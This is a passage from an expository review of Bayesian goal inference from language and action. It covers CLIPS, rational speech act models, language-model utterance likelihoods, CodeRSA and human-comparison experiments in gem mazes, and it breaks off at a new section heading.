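With equal priors, we divide each likelihood by the sum of all three, 0.01377. This gives posteriors of 0.73 for the yellow gem, 0.27 for the green and 0.01 for the blue, which sum to 1.01 because of rounding.

The language model almost rules out the blue gem, since her words are a hundred times less probable given a command about a blue key. But her words have the same probability, 0.010, given the best command for the yellow gem or the best command for the green. $P(c \mid \pi)$ separates these two, because someone after the green gem would ask for the red key alone only a third of the time.

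Each term requires a call to the language model, so a program could save computation by picking one command at random for each plan. On average this gives the right likelihood, but a single draw for the green gem could give 0.010, 0.001 or 0.00001. CLIPS avoids this noise by going through all the commands, but the computation grows quickly. A plan with six salient actions has 41 subsets of one to three actions, and a plan with twenty has 1,350, before the program discards any. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that listing everything becomes impractical with too many goals, plans and commands. They suggest using a language model to translate the utterance into a few probable commands, to focus the computation on those.

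### The 2023 version, and what silence means

Ying and colleagues used a simpler utterance model that followed only the optimal plan for each goal and put all the assistant's salient actions in the prompt, rather than a random subset. The prompt had seven examples and kept names such as "robot" and "key2", but also gave the colors.

In the three-gem illustration, someone who wants the green gem would then always mean to convey both the key and the door, so the likelihood for the green gem would be 0.001 rather than 0.00367. The next table compares this with CLIPS and with a version of CLIPS in which $K = 1$, so a speaker can mention only one step at a time.

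| What the speaker tries to convey | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ($K = 1$) | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Any subset of up to three steps (CLIPS) | 73% | 27% | 1% |
| Every step (2023 model) | 90% | 9% | 1% |

The language model's figures are the same in each row, so the considerable differences between rows come from the assumption about how much people leave out. The 2023 assumption seems too strict for everyday speech. People often ask for the first thing they need and leave the rest for later, so a model that assumes a full list will too readily rule out goals that require more help.

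The two models also treat silence differently. In the 2023 model, the person speaks with probability 0.95 if her plan includes a salient action for the robot, and with probability 0.05 if it doesn't. Silence is therefore 19 times as probable under a goal that requires no help as under one that does. In one of the test mazes, the person could walk straight to the green gem, while the other three gems were behind locked doors. If all four were equally probable beforehand, silence alone would raise the green gem's probability from 25% to about 86%. If she spoke, it would fall to about 2% even before the observer considered her words. She asked, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", and both the model and the human participants then gave the green gem a lower probability.

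In CLIPS, the person speaks with the same fixed probability whatever her plan is. This probability cancels in Bayes' rule, so silence favors no goal, and an instruction is evidence only through its words. That discards some evidence, since people who need help tend to ask for it. But CLIPS lets the person speak at any step, whereas the 2023 experiments placed the instruction at the start. If CLIPS applied the ratio of 19 at each step, three silent steps would favor a goal that needs no help by a factor of 6,859. Someone who hadn't asked yet would seem almost certain not to need help, so treating silence as neutral is safer.

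### Conditioning on the goal itself

The alternative, which Ma and colleagues use in their role-play prompt, is to leave out the plan and the command and put the goal straight into the prompt. Suppose the possible goals are "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the person says, "I'd like something sweet." The model should assign these words a higher probability if the person wants cocoa. No planner could improve on that, because the connection between cocoa and sweetness is general knowledge and doesn't depend on routes or the effort they take.

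This method covers far more goals than CLIPS. A goal can be anything a sentence can express, and nobody has to write formal rules for the environment or decide which actions are salient. This is a great advantage in open-ended dialogue, where the list of goals changes as people talk.

However, the model then has to work out unaided what each goal requires. If the prompt states only that the speaker wants the yellow gem, it gives no reason to expect a request for a red key. Even if the prompt described the whole maze, the model would have to find the route during the same pass that scores the words. It might also rely on a superficial match, such as red key with red gem. GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that could read images, made this match when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed it a picture of a maze and asked for the goal directly. It also misread the picture, so its answer is weak evidence about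 newer models or about models that receive a written map.

*Language and Experience* shows where direct conditioning works well. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built a program that learns video games partly from written advice by earlier players. Each hypothesis is a set of rules for the game. The program puts these rules in a prompt that asks for advice to a future player, then measures the probability that LLaMA-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, assigns to the exact message. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more probable if the rules say that yellow objects kill the player. The message is about rules that the prompt already states, so no planning step is needed between them. This also fits the mushroom model, since the future player will be acting alone for a long time and the adviser therefore has good reason to describe the game instead of dictating moves.

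Some speakers mix the two kinds of talk. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, therefore let a person's preferences affect her words in two ways, through the action she wants and directly. In the notation used here, their model is roughly

$$P(u \mid g) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid g) + (1 - \alpha)\,P_{\text{direct}}(u \mid g)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the speaker talks only about actions, which is essentially what CLIPS assumes. CLIPS would therefore have trouble if the woman named her goal instead, saying "I'm after the yellow gem." None of the commands makes that sentence probable. If it were equally improbable given each command, the three gems would remain equally likely.

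A mixture could fix this with little effect on the requests that the plan already explains. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9, and role-play gives "I'm after the yellow gem" a probability of 0.01 if she wants the yellow gem and 0.00001 if she wants any other. The yellow gem's posterior is then above 99%, provided that the sentence has a probability well below 0.00001 after every command. For the request for the red key, suppose that role-play doesn't help at all, giving the words a probability of 0.001 whichever gem she wants. The posterior is still 72%, 27% and 1%, almost the same as with the plan alone.

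## What makes the inference pragmatic: the words the speaker did not choose

Peter offers Mary coffee, and she answers, "I don't want to drink energizing drinks at this time of day." She has declined the coffee without mentioning it. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, use this exchange to illustrate an implicature, something a speaker communicates without putting it into words. Many implicatures depend on what the speaker could have said instead. "Some of the doors are locked" suggests that at least one is unlocked, although the sentence is still true if they are all locked. The listener assumes that someone who knew they were all locked would have said "all". Pragmatic inference here means drawing a conclusion from the speaker's choice among alternatives.

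The rational speech act model makes this reasoning quantitative. Suppose either only some of the doors are locked or all of them are, with equal probability. The speaker knows which is true and can say only "some" or "all". With $\alpha = 1$ and no utterance costs, the model gives the following probabilities.

| | Only some are locked | All are locked |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
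| Literal listener's belief after "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Probability that the speaker says "some" | 1 | 0.33 |
| Probability that the speaker says "all" | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If all the doors are locked, "some" makes the literal listener 50% sure of it, while "all" makes the listener certain. The speaker therefore says "some" with probability 0.5/1.5, or one third. If only some are locked, the speaker is three times as likely to say "some", so a pragmatic listener who hears it is 75% sure that only some are locked.

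This result depends heavily on the list of alternatives. If the speaker couldn't say "all", the listener would stay at 50%. If she could also say "only some", the listener would also end up at 50%, because a speaker who knew that a door was open would now usually say "only some". With three different wordings of "only some" on the list, the figure falls to 30%, and the listener draws the wrong inference. Penalizing longer phrases would help, but then someone has to decide how readily each alternative would occur to a speaker.

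In *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) used language models to estimate how expected the stronger, unspoken word was in context. The more expected it was, the more often people inferred that it didn't apply. However, expectedness robustly explained differences from one pair of words (such as "some" and "all") to another only when the alternatives were meanings rather than exact words. That is a good reason to count three wordings of "only some" as one alternative.

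The inference also requires the speaker to have chosen her words for a reason. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe an eye-tracking experiment in which people heard instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally looked at the tall cup sooner if there was a short one nearby, since "tall" is only worth saying if it distinguishes between cups. This effect disappeared when listeners believed the speaker had a language impairment and heard the speaker misname objects.

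### Does a language model already do this?

If a language model has learned what people actually say in each situation, it can arguably serve as the speaker in the table without anyone listing the alternatives or specifying how much effort each one takes to say. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to one, so each string's probability already reflects competition with the others. The more probability the model gives to "All of the doors are locked" from someone who knows that they are, the less it has left for "Some of the doors are locked". Applying Bayes' rule to these probabilities gives the pragmatic listener.

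Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a result that supports this view. They assume that the training text comes from "Gricean" speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. As *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) explains, the probability that such a speaker produces a text depends on how much information it carries and how much effort it takes to say. If one sentence entails another, adding the second takes extra words and tells the listener nothing new, which affects how often the two occur together. Merrill and colleagues show that one could recover which sentences entail which from a model that had learned these frequencies perfectly. Real models learn imperfectly, and real people often repeat themselves, so the theorem shows that text can teach a model about entailment but doesn't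 establish that real models have learned it this way.

Direct tests have been less encouraging. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, scored descriptions of objects with Llama3-8B-Instruct and with a rational speech act model. The two sets of scores had some positive correlation, but too little for them to call the language model a pragmatic speaker. They compared the language model with a theory rather than with people, so the mismatch could be due to either the language model or the theory.

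*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) does use human data. A rational speech act model that took both its priors and its utterance likelihoods from language models matched people's interpretations better than the language models' direct answers did. The match was better still when only the priors came from language models, which suggests that their likelihoods were less human-like than their priors. These likelihoods came from prompts asking for the probability of an utterance, so they may differ from string probabilities.

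The opposing view is that the language model in a system like CLIPS lacks the information needed for pragmatic inference. Its prompt contains a command and some examples but nothing about the maze, the other keys or what the robot might misunderstand, so any pragmatic inference has to come from the steps that select the command.

Both views seem right because they concern different probabilities. A language model prompted with the speaker's goal and situation predicts both what she would choose to mention and how she would word it, while a model prompted with a command predicts only the wording.

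### What CLIPS captures and what it leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe CLIPS as an application of rational speech act theory to cooperative planning, but acknowledge that it doesn't capture every reason a pragmatic speaker might have for preferring one utterance to another. It covers relevance, since commands come from the speaker's plan, and brevity, since they contain only a few salient actions. It has no literal listener, so it doesn't represent how the robot would interpret the words.

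Selecting commands at random still produces some pragmatic inference. In the earlier illustration, a woman who wants the green gem needs a blue door unlocked as well as the red key, and she asks for the key alone only a third of the time. If the only other goal is the yellow gem, which requires just the key, and she clearly asks for the key alone, CLIPS gives the yellow gem a probability of 75%. This matches the figure for "some", and the reason is similar, since she could have mentioned the door but didn't.

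The inference would be stronger if the speaker considered the listener. A literal listener who hears a request for the key alone gives the green gem a probability of 50%, while a mention of the door makes the green gem certain. With $\alpha = 1$, a speaker who wants the green gem would ask for the key alone a fifth of the time (0.5 out of a total of 2.5), so hearing that request would raise the probability of the yellow gem to 83%. With $\alpha = 3$, it would rise to 94%.

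A stronger inference can sometimes make an assistant less helpful. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test mazes, the player asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS correctly picks up both. An assistant that took "the red key" to mean only one key would do worse.

The lack of a listener in the model matters more when a description fits several objects. Suppose one red key is beside the robot, another is across the maze, and each leads to a different gem. If the woman wanted the far key, she would expect the robot to probably bring the near one, so she would add something like "the one by the wall". Saying just "the red key" is therefore evidence that she wants the near key. CLIPS does not account for this evidence, because both plans produce the same command.

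As an improvement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning which actions are salient by estimating how distinctive each is of a particular goal and plan. This would make informative actions more likely to appear in a command, though the speaker still wouldn't adapt to a particular listener.

### Irony and sampled alternatives

The standard rational speech act model also gives zero probability to any meaning for which the utterance is literally false, as Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)²*. If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, then under the model they must like blizzards. Earlier versions avoided this by modeling the speaker's emotions. *(RSA)²* instead adds a variable $r$ for the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as literal speech, irony or hyperbole. Each strategy has its own function, used in place of literal truth, for how well an utterance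 fits a meaning. Under irony, for example, "amazing" fits terrible weather.

For a given strategy, the speaker model is

$$S_1(u \mid m, r) \propto L_0(m \mid u, r)^{\alpha}\, P(u)$$

The listener works out an interpretation for each strategy and averages them, weighting each by the probability of its strategy given the utterance and the situation. The utterance prior $P(u)$ is the probability of these words in this situation before the listener considers what the speaker means. It plays the same role as the cost $c(u)$ in the original model, since a costly utterance has a low prior.

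The first tests used no language model. For exaggerated and rounded prices, the model's probabilities differed from people's by 0.0467 on average, slightly worse than the 0.0436 of an earlier model that included emotions. For ironic remarks about the weather, the average difference was 0.1229, slightly better than the earlier 0.1278, but in this test a small neural network had learned the strategy functions from part of the human data.

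Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then applied the method to 50 short stories, half of them ironic, each with four possible meanings. In one, a teacher says of a student who did poorly on an exam, "This one is really sharp." They took the probabilities of meanings and strategies from Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to multiple-choice questions. They generated alternative remarks by having a base version of Llama-8B continue each story 50 times from the opening quotation mark, and they used its probability of generating each remark as the utterance prior.

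The table shows the average probability that each listener gave to the correct meaning.

| Treatment of strategies | Without alternatives ($L_0$) | With alternatives ($L_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Weighted by probability | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Most probable strategy only | 0.85 | 0.84 |

A listener that ignores alternatives performed best. Adding strategies helped with irony, raising the probability of the correct meaning from 0.48 for the literal listener to more than 0.8 in every version. But on sincere remarks that probability fell from 0.95 to 0.77 for the best version overall, largely because Mistral too often classified sincere speakers as insincere.

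Even the gains in the right-hand column had little to do with alternatives. The pragmatic listener also uses a prior over meanings, and making this prior uniform lowered the column's three figures to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.51, well below the literal listener's. Making the utterance prior uniform improved the results very slightly. The researchers attribute this to the sampled alternatives, which tended to state the intended meaning outright, as in "Her scores were well below average." A speaker with that meaning then has many ways to express it, so the remark he actually made gets little probability. The extra wordings of "only some" caused the same problem with the doors. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest generating alternatives for each possible meaning separately.

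### Programs and the instructions they would have prompted

CodeRSA, from *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025), does roughly that for computer programs. An instruction to write code often fits several programs, and a common remedy is to generate many and pick the best. CodeRSA treats the instruction as the utterance and the programs as its possible meanings. A language model writes ten programs for an instruction $u$, then describes what each program $m_i$ does. The description, $u_i$, stands for what a user would have said if they had wanted that program.

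Every pair of programs then goes through a contest. Program $i$ beats program $j$ if $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \log \frac{P(m_i \mid u)}{P(m_i \mid u_j)} - \log \frac{P(m_j \mid u)}{P(m_j \mid u_i)}$$

The first term measures how much better the user's instruction predicts program $i$ than the rival's description does. The second does the same for program $j$. Each fraction compares probabilities of the same program, so long programs are not penalized for their length. To score a program, the method puts its share of wins and its average log-probability over all eleven instructions on a common scale, then combines them.

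One task asked for the product of the first even and the first odd number in a list. The most probable program given the instruction multiplied two inputs and ignored the list. It was about 800,000 times as probable as a correct program. But its description mentioned only multiplying an even number and an odd one, which was much less specific than the user's instruction. This program won four of its nine contests, while the correct program won all nine.

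Cao and colleagues tested four open models on three sets of programming problems, repeating each test with five sets of generated programs. The next table averages their results over the four models. CoderReviewer, an earlier method, multiplies the probability of the program given the instruction by the probability of the instruction given the program, so its second factor is an utterance likelihood. Consensus-WUCS favors programs that share words with the other generated programs.

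| Percentage of correct choices | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.6 | 59.1 | 31.3 |
| Program given instruction | 54.0 | 63.9 | 30.7 |
| CoderReviewer | 56.8 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Consensus-WUCS | 56.1 | 66.9 | 32.4 |
| CodeRSA, contests only | 54.5 | 61.9 | 33.1 |
| CodeRSA | 61.2 | 68.9 | 34.8 |

CodeRSA had the best average in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set. Its lead was often small, and only four combinations showed a statistically significant advantage over CoderReviewer in most of the five repeats. The contests alone beat CoderReviewer in five of the 12, so comparing alternatives seems to help mainly when something else keeps the ranking stable.

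On four of the combinations, Cao and colleagues also compared all eleven instructions at once, as the standard rational speech act model requires. This did worse than CodeRSA on all four, and it beat CoderReviewer on two and lost to it on the other two. They again attribute the weaker results to paraphrases. Several descriptions with the same meaning add up in the denominator and reduce the probability of the user's own wording, while a pairwise comparison counts each one only once.

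The method is also slow, because it scores every program under every instruction. Choosing among ten programs took 3.16 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.42 seconds for CoderReviewer. When CoderReviewer first narrowed the ten programs to five, the time fell to 1.24 seconds, with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Do a model's speaker and listener agree?

These systems use Bayes' rule to derive the listener from the speaker. A language model can also answer directly as either one, and its answers in the two roles should be consistent. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested for this consistency with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something implies believing it.

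They tested 12 models, eleven open ones and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without reasoning. Overall, the models rated such sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. Their ratings also depended on the situation. If the speaker, Robin, was reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 points on average with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 for an ordinary sentence.

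The second test used 12 situations that differed in the facts and in Robin's evidence, beliefs and purpose. As speakers, the models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. As listeners, they rated how likely each situation was, given the sentence. A listener who hears a sentence should rule out any situation in which Robin would never say it, whatever its prior probability.

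Most of the models' listeners didn't do this. Zheng and colleagues took the situations in which a model's speaker would never use the Moorean sentence and measured the share that its listener still accepted. Without reasoning, the share was between 2% and 34%, depending on the model family. With reasoning, it rose in every family, to between 27% and 58%. This may be because the models, in their chains of reasoning, often cited Moore's paradox or a rule about assertion, or found another reading of the sentence, and never worked from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert.

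Many of the mismatches involved cases like Robin's. She has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but her fear makes her believe it isn't. As speakers, most models had her say that the skywalk wasn't safe, and never the Moorean sentence "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." As listeners, they answered that she might have said that sentence. By Zheng and colleagues' own analysis, the sentence is acceptable here, so the listener's answer is better. This is awkward for the likelihood approach, which relies on the models' answers as speakers.

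The ratings aren't string probabilities, and Moorean sentences are unusual, so the size of the mismatch may not carry over to requests for keys. But Imran and colleagues used string probabilities and also found a mismatch between likelihoods and updated beliefs. Bayes' rule makes an assistant's beliefs consistent with its speaker model even if that model is wrong. If the model gives Robin's words a probability of zero in her true situation, the assistant rules that situation out, and no later evidence can raise its probability above zero. Setting a small minimum for every likelihood would at least keep the situation possible.

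## Combining words with actions

In the three-gem illustration, the woman's request for the red key made the yellow gem the most probable goal, at 73%. But she is also walking, and the direction she takes is evidence too. Ying and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods:

$$P(g \mid u, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid \pi_g)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, \pi_g)$$

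Here $\pi_g$ is the joint policy for goal $g$, $s_\tau$ is the state of the maze at step $\tau$, and $a_\tau$ is the action at that step.

Multiplying the likelihoods of words and actions is correct only if the two are independent given the plan. When the plan is unknown, they are related, since someone who asks for a red key is more likely than other people to walk to a red door. The model assumes that this relationship exists only because the plan produces both the request and the steps. Under this assumption, an observer who already knew the plan would learn nothing more about the speaker's route from hearing the request.

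Mistakes can break this assumption. Suppose one in ten people who want the yellow gem confuse two doors and then talk and walk exactly like someone who wants the green gem, while the other nine never do. When a person behaves this way, her words are ten times as probable if she wants the green gem as if she wants the yellow one, and so are her steps. Multiplying the two factors gives 100, but the right factor is ten, because a single confusion would explain both her words and her steps.

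### Updating step by step

The program doesn't have to redo the whole calculation whenever she moves. It keeps a weight for each goal and multiplies it by the likelihood of each new piece of evidence. If she speaks at the start, the update is

$$w_0^g = P(g)\,P(u \mid \pi_g), \qquad w_t^g = w_{t-1}^g\,P(a_t \mid s_t, \pi_g), \qquad P_t(g) = \frac{w_t^g}{\sum_{g'} w_t^{g'}}$$

In CLIPS she can speak at any step, so the program multiplies in an utterance likelihood whenever she does.

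In the illustration, the weights after her request are 0.010 for the yellow gem, 0.00367 for the green and 0.0001 for the blue (leaving out the equal priors). She then takes a step toward the blue door. Someone who wants the yellow gem has little reason to go that way, so let the probability of this step be 0.1 if she wants the yellow gem and 0.6 if she wants either of the others. The new weights are 0.001, 0.0022 and 0.00006. Dividing each by their sum gives the third row of this table, and the last row adds a second step with the same probabilities.

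| Evidence | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 73% | 27% | 1% |
| One step alone | 8% | 46% | 46% |
| Words and one step | 31% | 68% | 2% |
| Words and two steps | 7% | 91% | 2% |

Her words alone favor the yellow gem, but one step toward the blue door makes the green gem the most probable goal. The step is equally likely whether she wants the green gem or the blue one, but green is the only goal that explains both the step and her words reasonably well. Only her words can separate green from blue, since both goals predict any further steps toward the blue door equally.

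A single sentence can provide as much evidence about a person's goal as many steps, because each step usually adds only a little. If each step favors one goal over another by a factor of 1.26, it takes twenty steps to match a request with a likelihood ratio of 100. Words and steps are therefore weighted correctly only if both sets of probabilities are on the right scale. A language model whose likelihoods are too extreme would give the person's words too much weight, and a planner built to assume that she acts more precisely than she does would give her steps too much weight.

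CLIPS partly adjusts how much weight it gives a person's actions. It considers 33 values of $\beta$, the parameter for how reliably she picks the lower-cost action, from 0.125 to 32. After every action, it updates the probabilities of these values for each possible goal. If she has wandered a lot on the way to a supposed goal, low values become more probable, and her next steps count for less. CLIPS has no similar parameter for how carefully she speaks.

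Both systems also have to plan fast enough to follow her actions as she takes them. They build on Sequential Inverse Plan Search, an algorithm from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020). It extends its hypothetical plans as new actions arrive instead of planning every route in full beforehand. The original algorithm tracks a random sample of hypotheses. With only four gems, the later systems can consider every hypothesis and compute the posterior exactly, given their model.

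### Why the assistant must ignore its own actions

An onlooker can also learn from the robot's actions. If the robot fetches a blue key, the team's plan probably needs one. The onlooker that Ying and colleagues modeled therefore multiplies in the likelihoods of both agents' actions.

The same formula can mislead a robot that has to infer the goal itself, because it counts the robot's own actions as evidence. Suppose that one gem requires the robot's help and another doesn't. Under the joint plan for the first, the robot would wait at any given step with probability 0.1, and under the plan for the second with probability 0.9. The robot doesn't yet know the goal, so it waits for three steps. Each wait shifts its odds by a factor of nine, or 729 in all, toward the gem that requires no help, which gives it even more reason to wait. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of this problem in earlier work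 on cooperative inference.

The mistake is to treat the robot's action as if it came from someone who knew the goal. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call such errors self-delusions and illustrate them with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A program has a perfect model of an expert who always knows which box holds the prize and opens it. The program doesn't know where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by choosing a box at random. If it then updates on its choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that it has picked the prize, when the correct probability is still one half.

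The remedy is the do-operator, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl for an action that someone sets from outside the model. Writing $\mathrm{do}(a)$ instead of $a$ cuts the link between the action and its usual causes, so the action is no longer evidence about them. If $\theta$ is the location of the prize, then $P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$. For CLIPS, with $a^h$ for the human's actions and $a^r$ for the robot's, the posterior becomes

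$$P(g \mid u, a^h_{1:t}, \mathrm{do}(a^r_{1:t})) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid \pi_g)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(a^h_\tau \mid s_\tau, \pi_g)$$

The robot's formula differs from the onlooker's only in leaving out the likelihood of the robot's own actions. The robot can still learn from the effects of those actions, as the program with the boxes learns where the prize is by opening a box and looking inside. If the robot picks up a red key and the woman comes to meet it, her movement is evidence, and the program scores how likely that movement is in a state that the robot's action helped to create.

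Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give a reason that doesn't involve causes. The woman's joint policy is only her idea of what the robot will do. The robot chooses its actions by a different policy, so the joint policy gives the wrong probabilities for those actions.

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), one of the papers they criticize, did well with the onlooker's formula. It simulated chefs that divided the work in a kitchen without talking. Each chef estimated who was doing which task by updating on everyone's actions, including its own. Pairs of these chefs finished in 35.3 steps on average, compared with 37.6 for pairs that didn't update on behavior. This may have worked because nobody had settled the division of labor in advance. A chef that starts on the tomatoes helps make them its job. Ortega and colleagues note that conditioning and intervening give the same answer if the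 action causes the hidden variable, rather than the other way round. The woman's goal, however, was fixed before the robot acted, so the robot can't turn it into a goal that needs no help by waiting.

The person's actions also need careful interpretation, because she chooses them based on what she knows, which may differ from the robot's information. If someone else moves the red key while she is out of the room, her walk to its old place is still evidence that she wants it. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) let an event affect a judgment about a person's state of mind only if the relevant person had access to it, it comes from a suitable source, and it bears on the question. Under the source condition, an utterance is evidence of what someone said, but doesn't establish that it is true.

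They tested the first condition with 50 stories in which an object could move with or without a character seeing it. When the character didn't see the move, keeping a separate record of what each character had seen raised accuracy about that character's belief from 22% to 99%. Both versions were always right about where the object really was. In the mazes everyone can see everything, so CLIPS can score the woman's words and steps against the true state, but a robot in a house would need something like these separate records.

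### The 2023 experiment

Ying and colleagues tested whether the formula matches how people combine words and actions when they watch a team. They made six mazes, each with four colored gems, and two to four sequences of moves for each maze, which gave 20 animations in total. A planner generated some of the moves, and the researchers adjusted others by hand to make them more varied and ambiguous. At the start of each animation, the human character gave an instruction written by the researchers, such as "Pass me the blue key".

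The researchers recruited 120 people in the United States. Half saw the animations with the instructions and half without, and each person judged 10 of the 20. The animation paused at four or five points, and participants ticked every gem that seemed a likely goal. The researchers divided the probability equally among the ticked gems, so two ticks counted as 50% each. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy. The researchers left out of the analysis one person from the group with instructions, whose score was unusually low.

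The model began with equal probabilities for the four gems. Its only adjustable setting was the temperature $T$, which is $1/\beta$. Ying and colleagues tried nine values between 0.0625 and 16 and kept $T = 1$, which best matched people's answers across the two groups. The result doesn't depend on this exact value, since many others also matched well, though the fit declined once $T$ rose above 2.

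They measured the match with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model's evidence | People's evidence | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | Words and actions | 0.965 | 0.958–0.972 |
| Actions | Actions | 0.925 | 0.899–0.945 |
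| Actions | Words and actions | 0.87 | 0.827–0.903 |

The last row is the most useful for judging the role of language. A model that ignores the instructions still correlates at 0.87 with people who read them, because the actions usually reveal the goal by the end of an animation. Squaring the correlations shows that the model accounts for 76% of the variation in average human judgments when it ignores the instructions and 93% when it uses them. This increase, rather than the 0.965 correlation by itself, is the evidence that the model handles words well.

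The instructions mattered most at the beginning. This table gives the average probability that the model and the participants assigned to the true goal.

| | First pause | Middle pause | Last pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

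Nobody had moved at the first pause, so the model without instructions scored at chance, which was 0.25 with four gems. Adding a single instruction raised the score to 0.64. That score had barely risen by the middle pause, probably because the early moves mostly carried out the request. If the human asks the robot to open a blue door and two gems lie beyond it, the robot's fetching the blue key doesn't show which gem she wants, but her later movements do.

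In the maze where she asks the robot to unlock the blue door, for example, the request made the red gem, which was nearer a red door, seem less likely and left the yellow and blue gems as the main candidates. People who saw only the actions still gave some probability to the green gem, which she could reach without help, even after the robot had picked up the blue key. Their judgments came to match the other group's when the robot unlocked the door. Instructions also made people agree more, reducing the standard deviation of their ratings from 0.188 to 0.150.

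The experiment has two limitations as a test of the language model. Ying and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, so the results don't show how well the method works on instructions people phrase themselves. They also compared the full model only with one that ignores words. A simpler utterance model, perhaps one that matched the colors in the request to those in the plan, might have done nearly as well on these mazes.

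### What a match with average judgments means

A model's probabilities can correlate highly with people's and still differ from them. *Machine individuality* (2026), which compares language models' ratings of words with people's, notes that Pearson's coefficient doesn't change if one set of numbers is shifted or rescaled. Suppose that people give one gem 70% and the other three 10% each, while a model gives the first 40% and the others 20% each. If the model shrinks every human judgment toward 25% by the same proportion, the correlation is a perfect 1. But the first gem is seven times as likely as any other by people's figures, and only twice as likely by the model's. An assistant deciding whether to fetch a key before it is sure could act very differently on the two sets of figures.

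The average may also describe no one. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, give the example of The Dress, a photograph that divided viewers over the color of a dress. The average answer suggests great uncertainty, although each viewer was quite sure. Likewise, an average of 50% for the yellow gem could mean that everyone was undecided or that half the participants were certain of it and half ruled it out. Ying, Collins and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers. *Moving beyond qualitative evaluations of Bayesian models of cognition* raises a similar concern about Bayesian models generally, which researchers often compare with averaged data despite large differences between individuals.

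Ticking boxes can also distort the average in the other direction. If all thirty people who judge an animation give one gem an 80% chance and another 20%, each can expect the largest accuracy bonus by ticking only the first. The recorded average is then 100%, though nobody was certain. For the same reason, the gap between the model's 0.64 and people's 0.51 at the first pause is only a rough comparison of how well each inferred the goal.

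Individuals also differ from the average in the later CLIPS experiment. The median participant's goal judgments correlated at 0.85 with the mean judgment, compared with 0.93 for CLIPS. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual answers, so a good model can easily match the average better than most participants do without being more human than they are. A close match also doesn't show that people plan for each gem and multiply likelihoods, since a different process could produce similar answers.

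Even so, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) again scored models by their correlation with human ratings in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, which extended the two-player mazes to 30 animations. They reason that such judgments have no correct answer to compare with. No fact determines whether a gem in a single ambiguous scene deserves 60% or 70%, but across many scenes one can check whether goals given 70% are correct about 70% of the time. An assistant needs that calibration more than it needs to match the average observer's ratings.

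### Letting a language model combine the evidence

A language model can also combine words and movements without an explicit formula. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) gave models written problems in which a simulated person moves through the same kind of maze and then gives an instruction. Of the 20 instructions, 8 were clear, 6 left out necessary information and 6 were ambiguous. In one problem, the person walks to a red door and asks for the red key, but a yellow door also blocks the way to the gem, so the right response is to bring both keys.

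With seven worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as 52 human participants, who had received only two. GPT-4V had done badly on similar mazes when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed it pictures, so a written description and worked examples may help considerably. The better argument for the explicit formula is that it gives a probability for every goal and shows how much each word or step contributed, since these results make it hard to argue that language models can't combine the two kinds of evidence. Saad and colleagues' system returns a reply, a plan and an explanation, so an assistant would have to get the probabilities some other way to hedge between two gems.

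## Choosing how to help while the goal is uncertain

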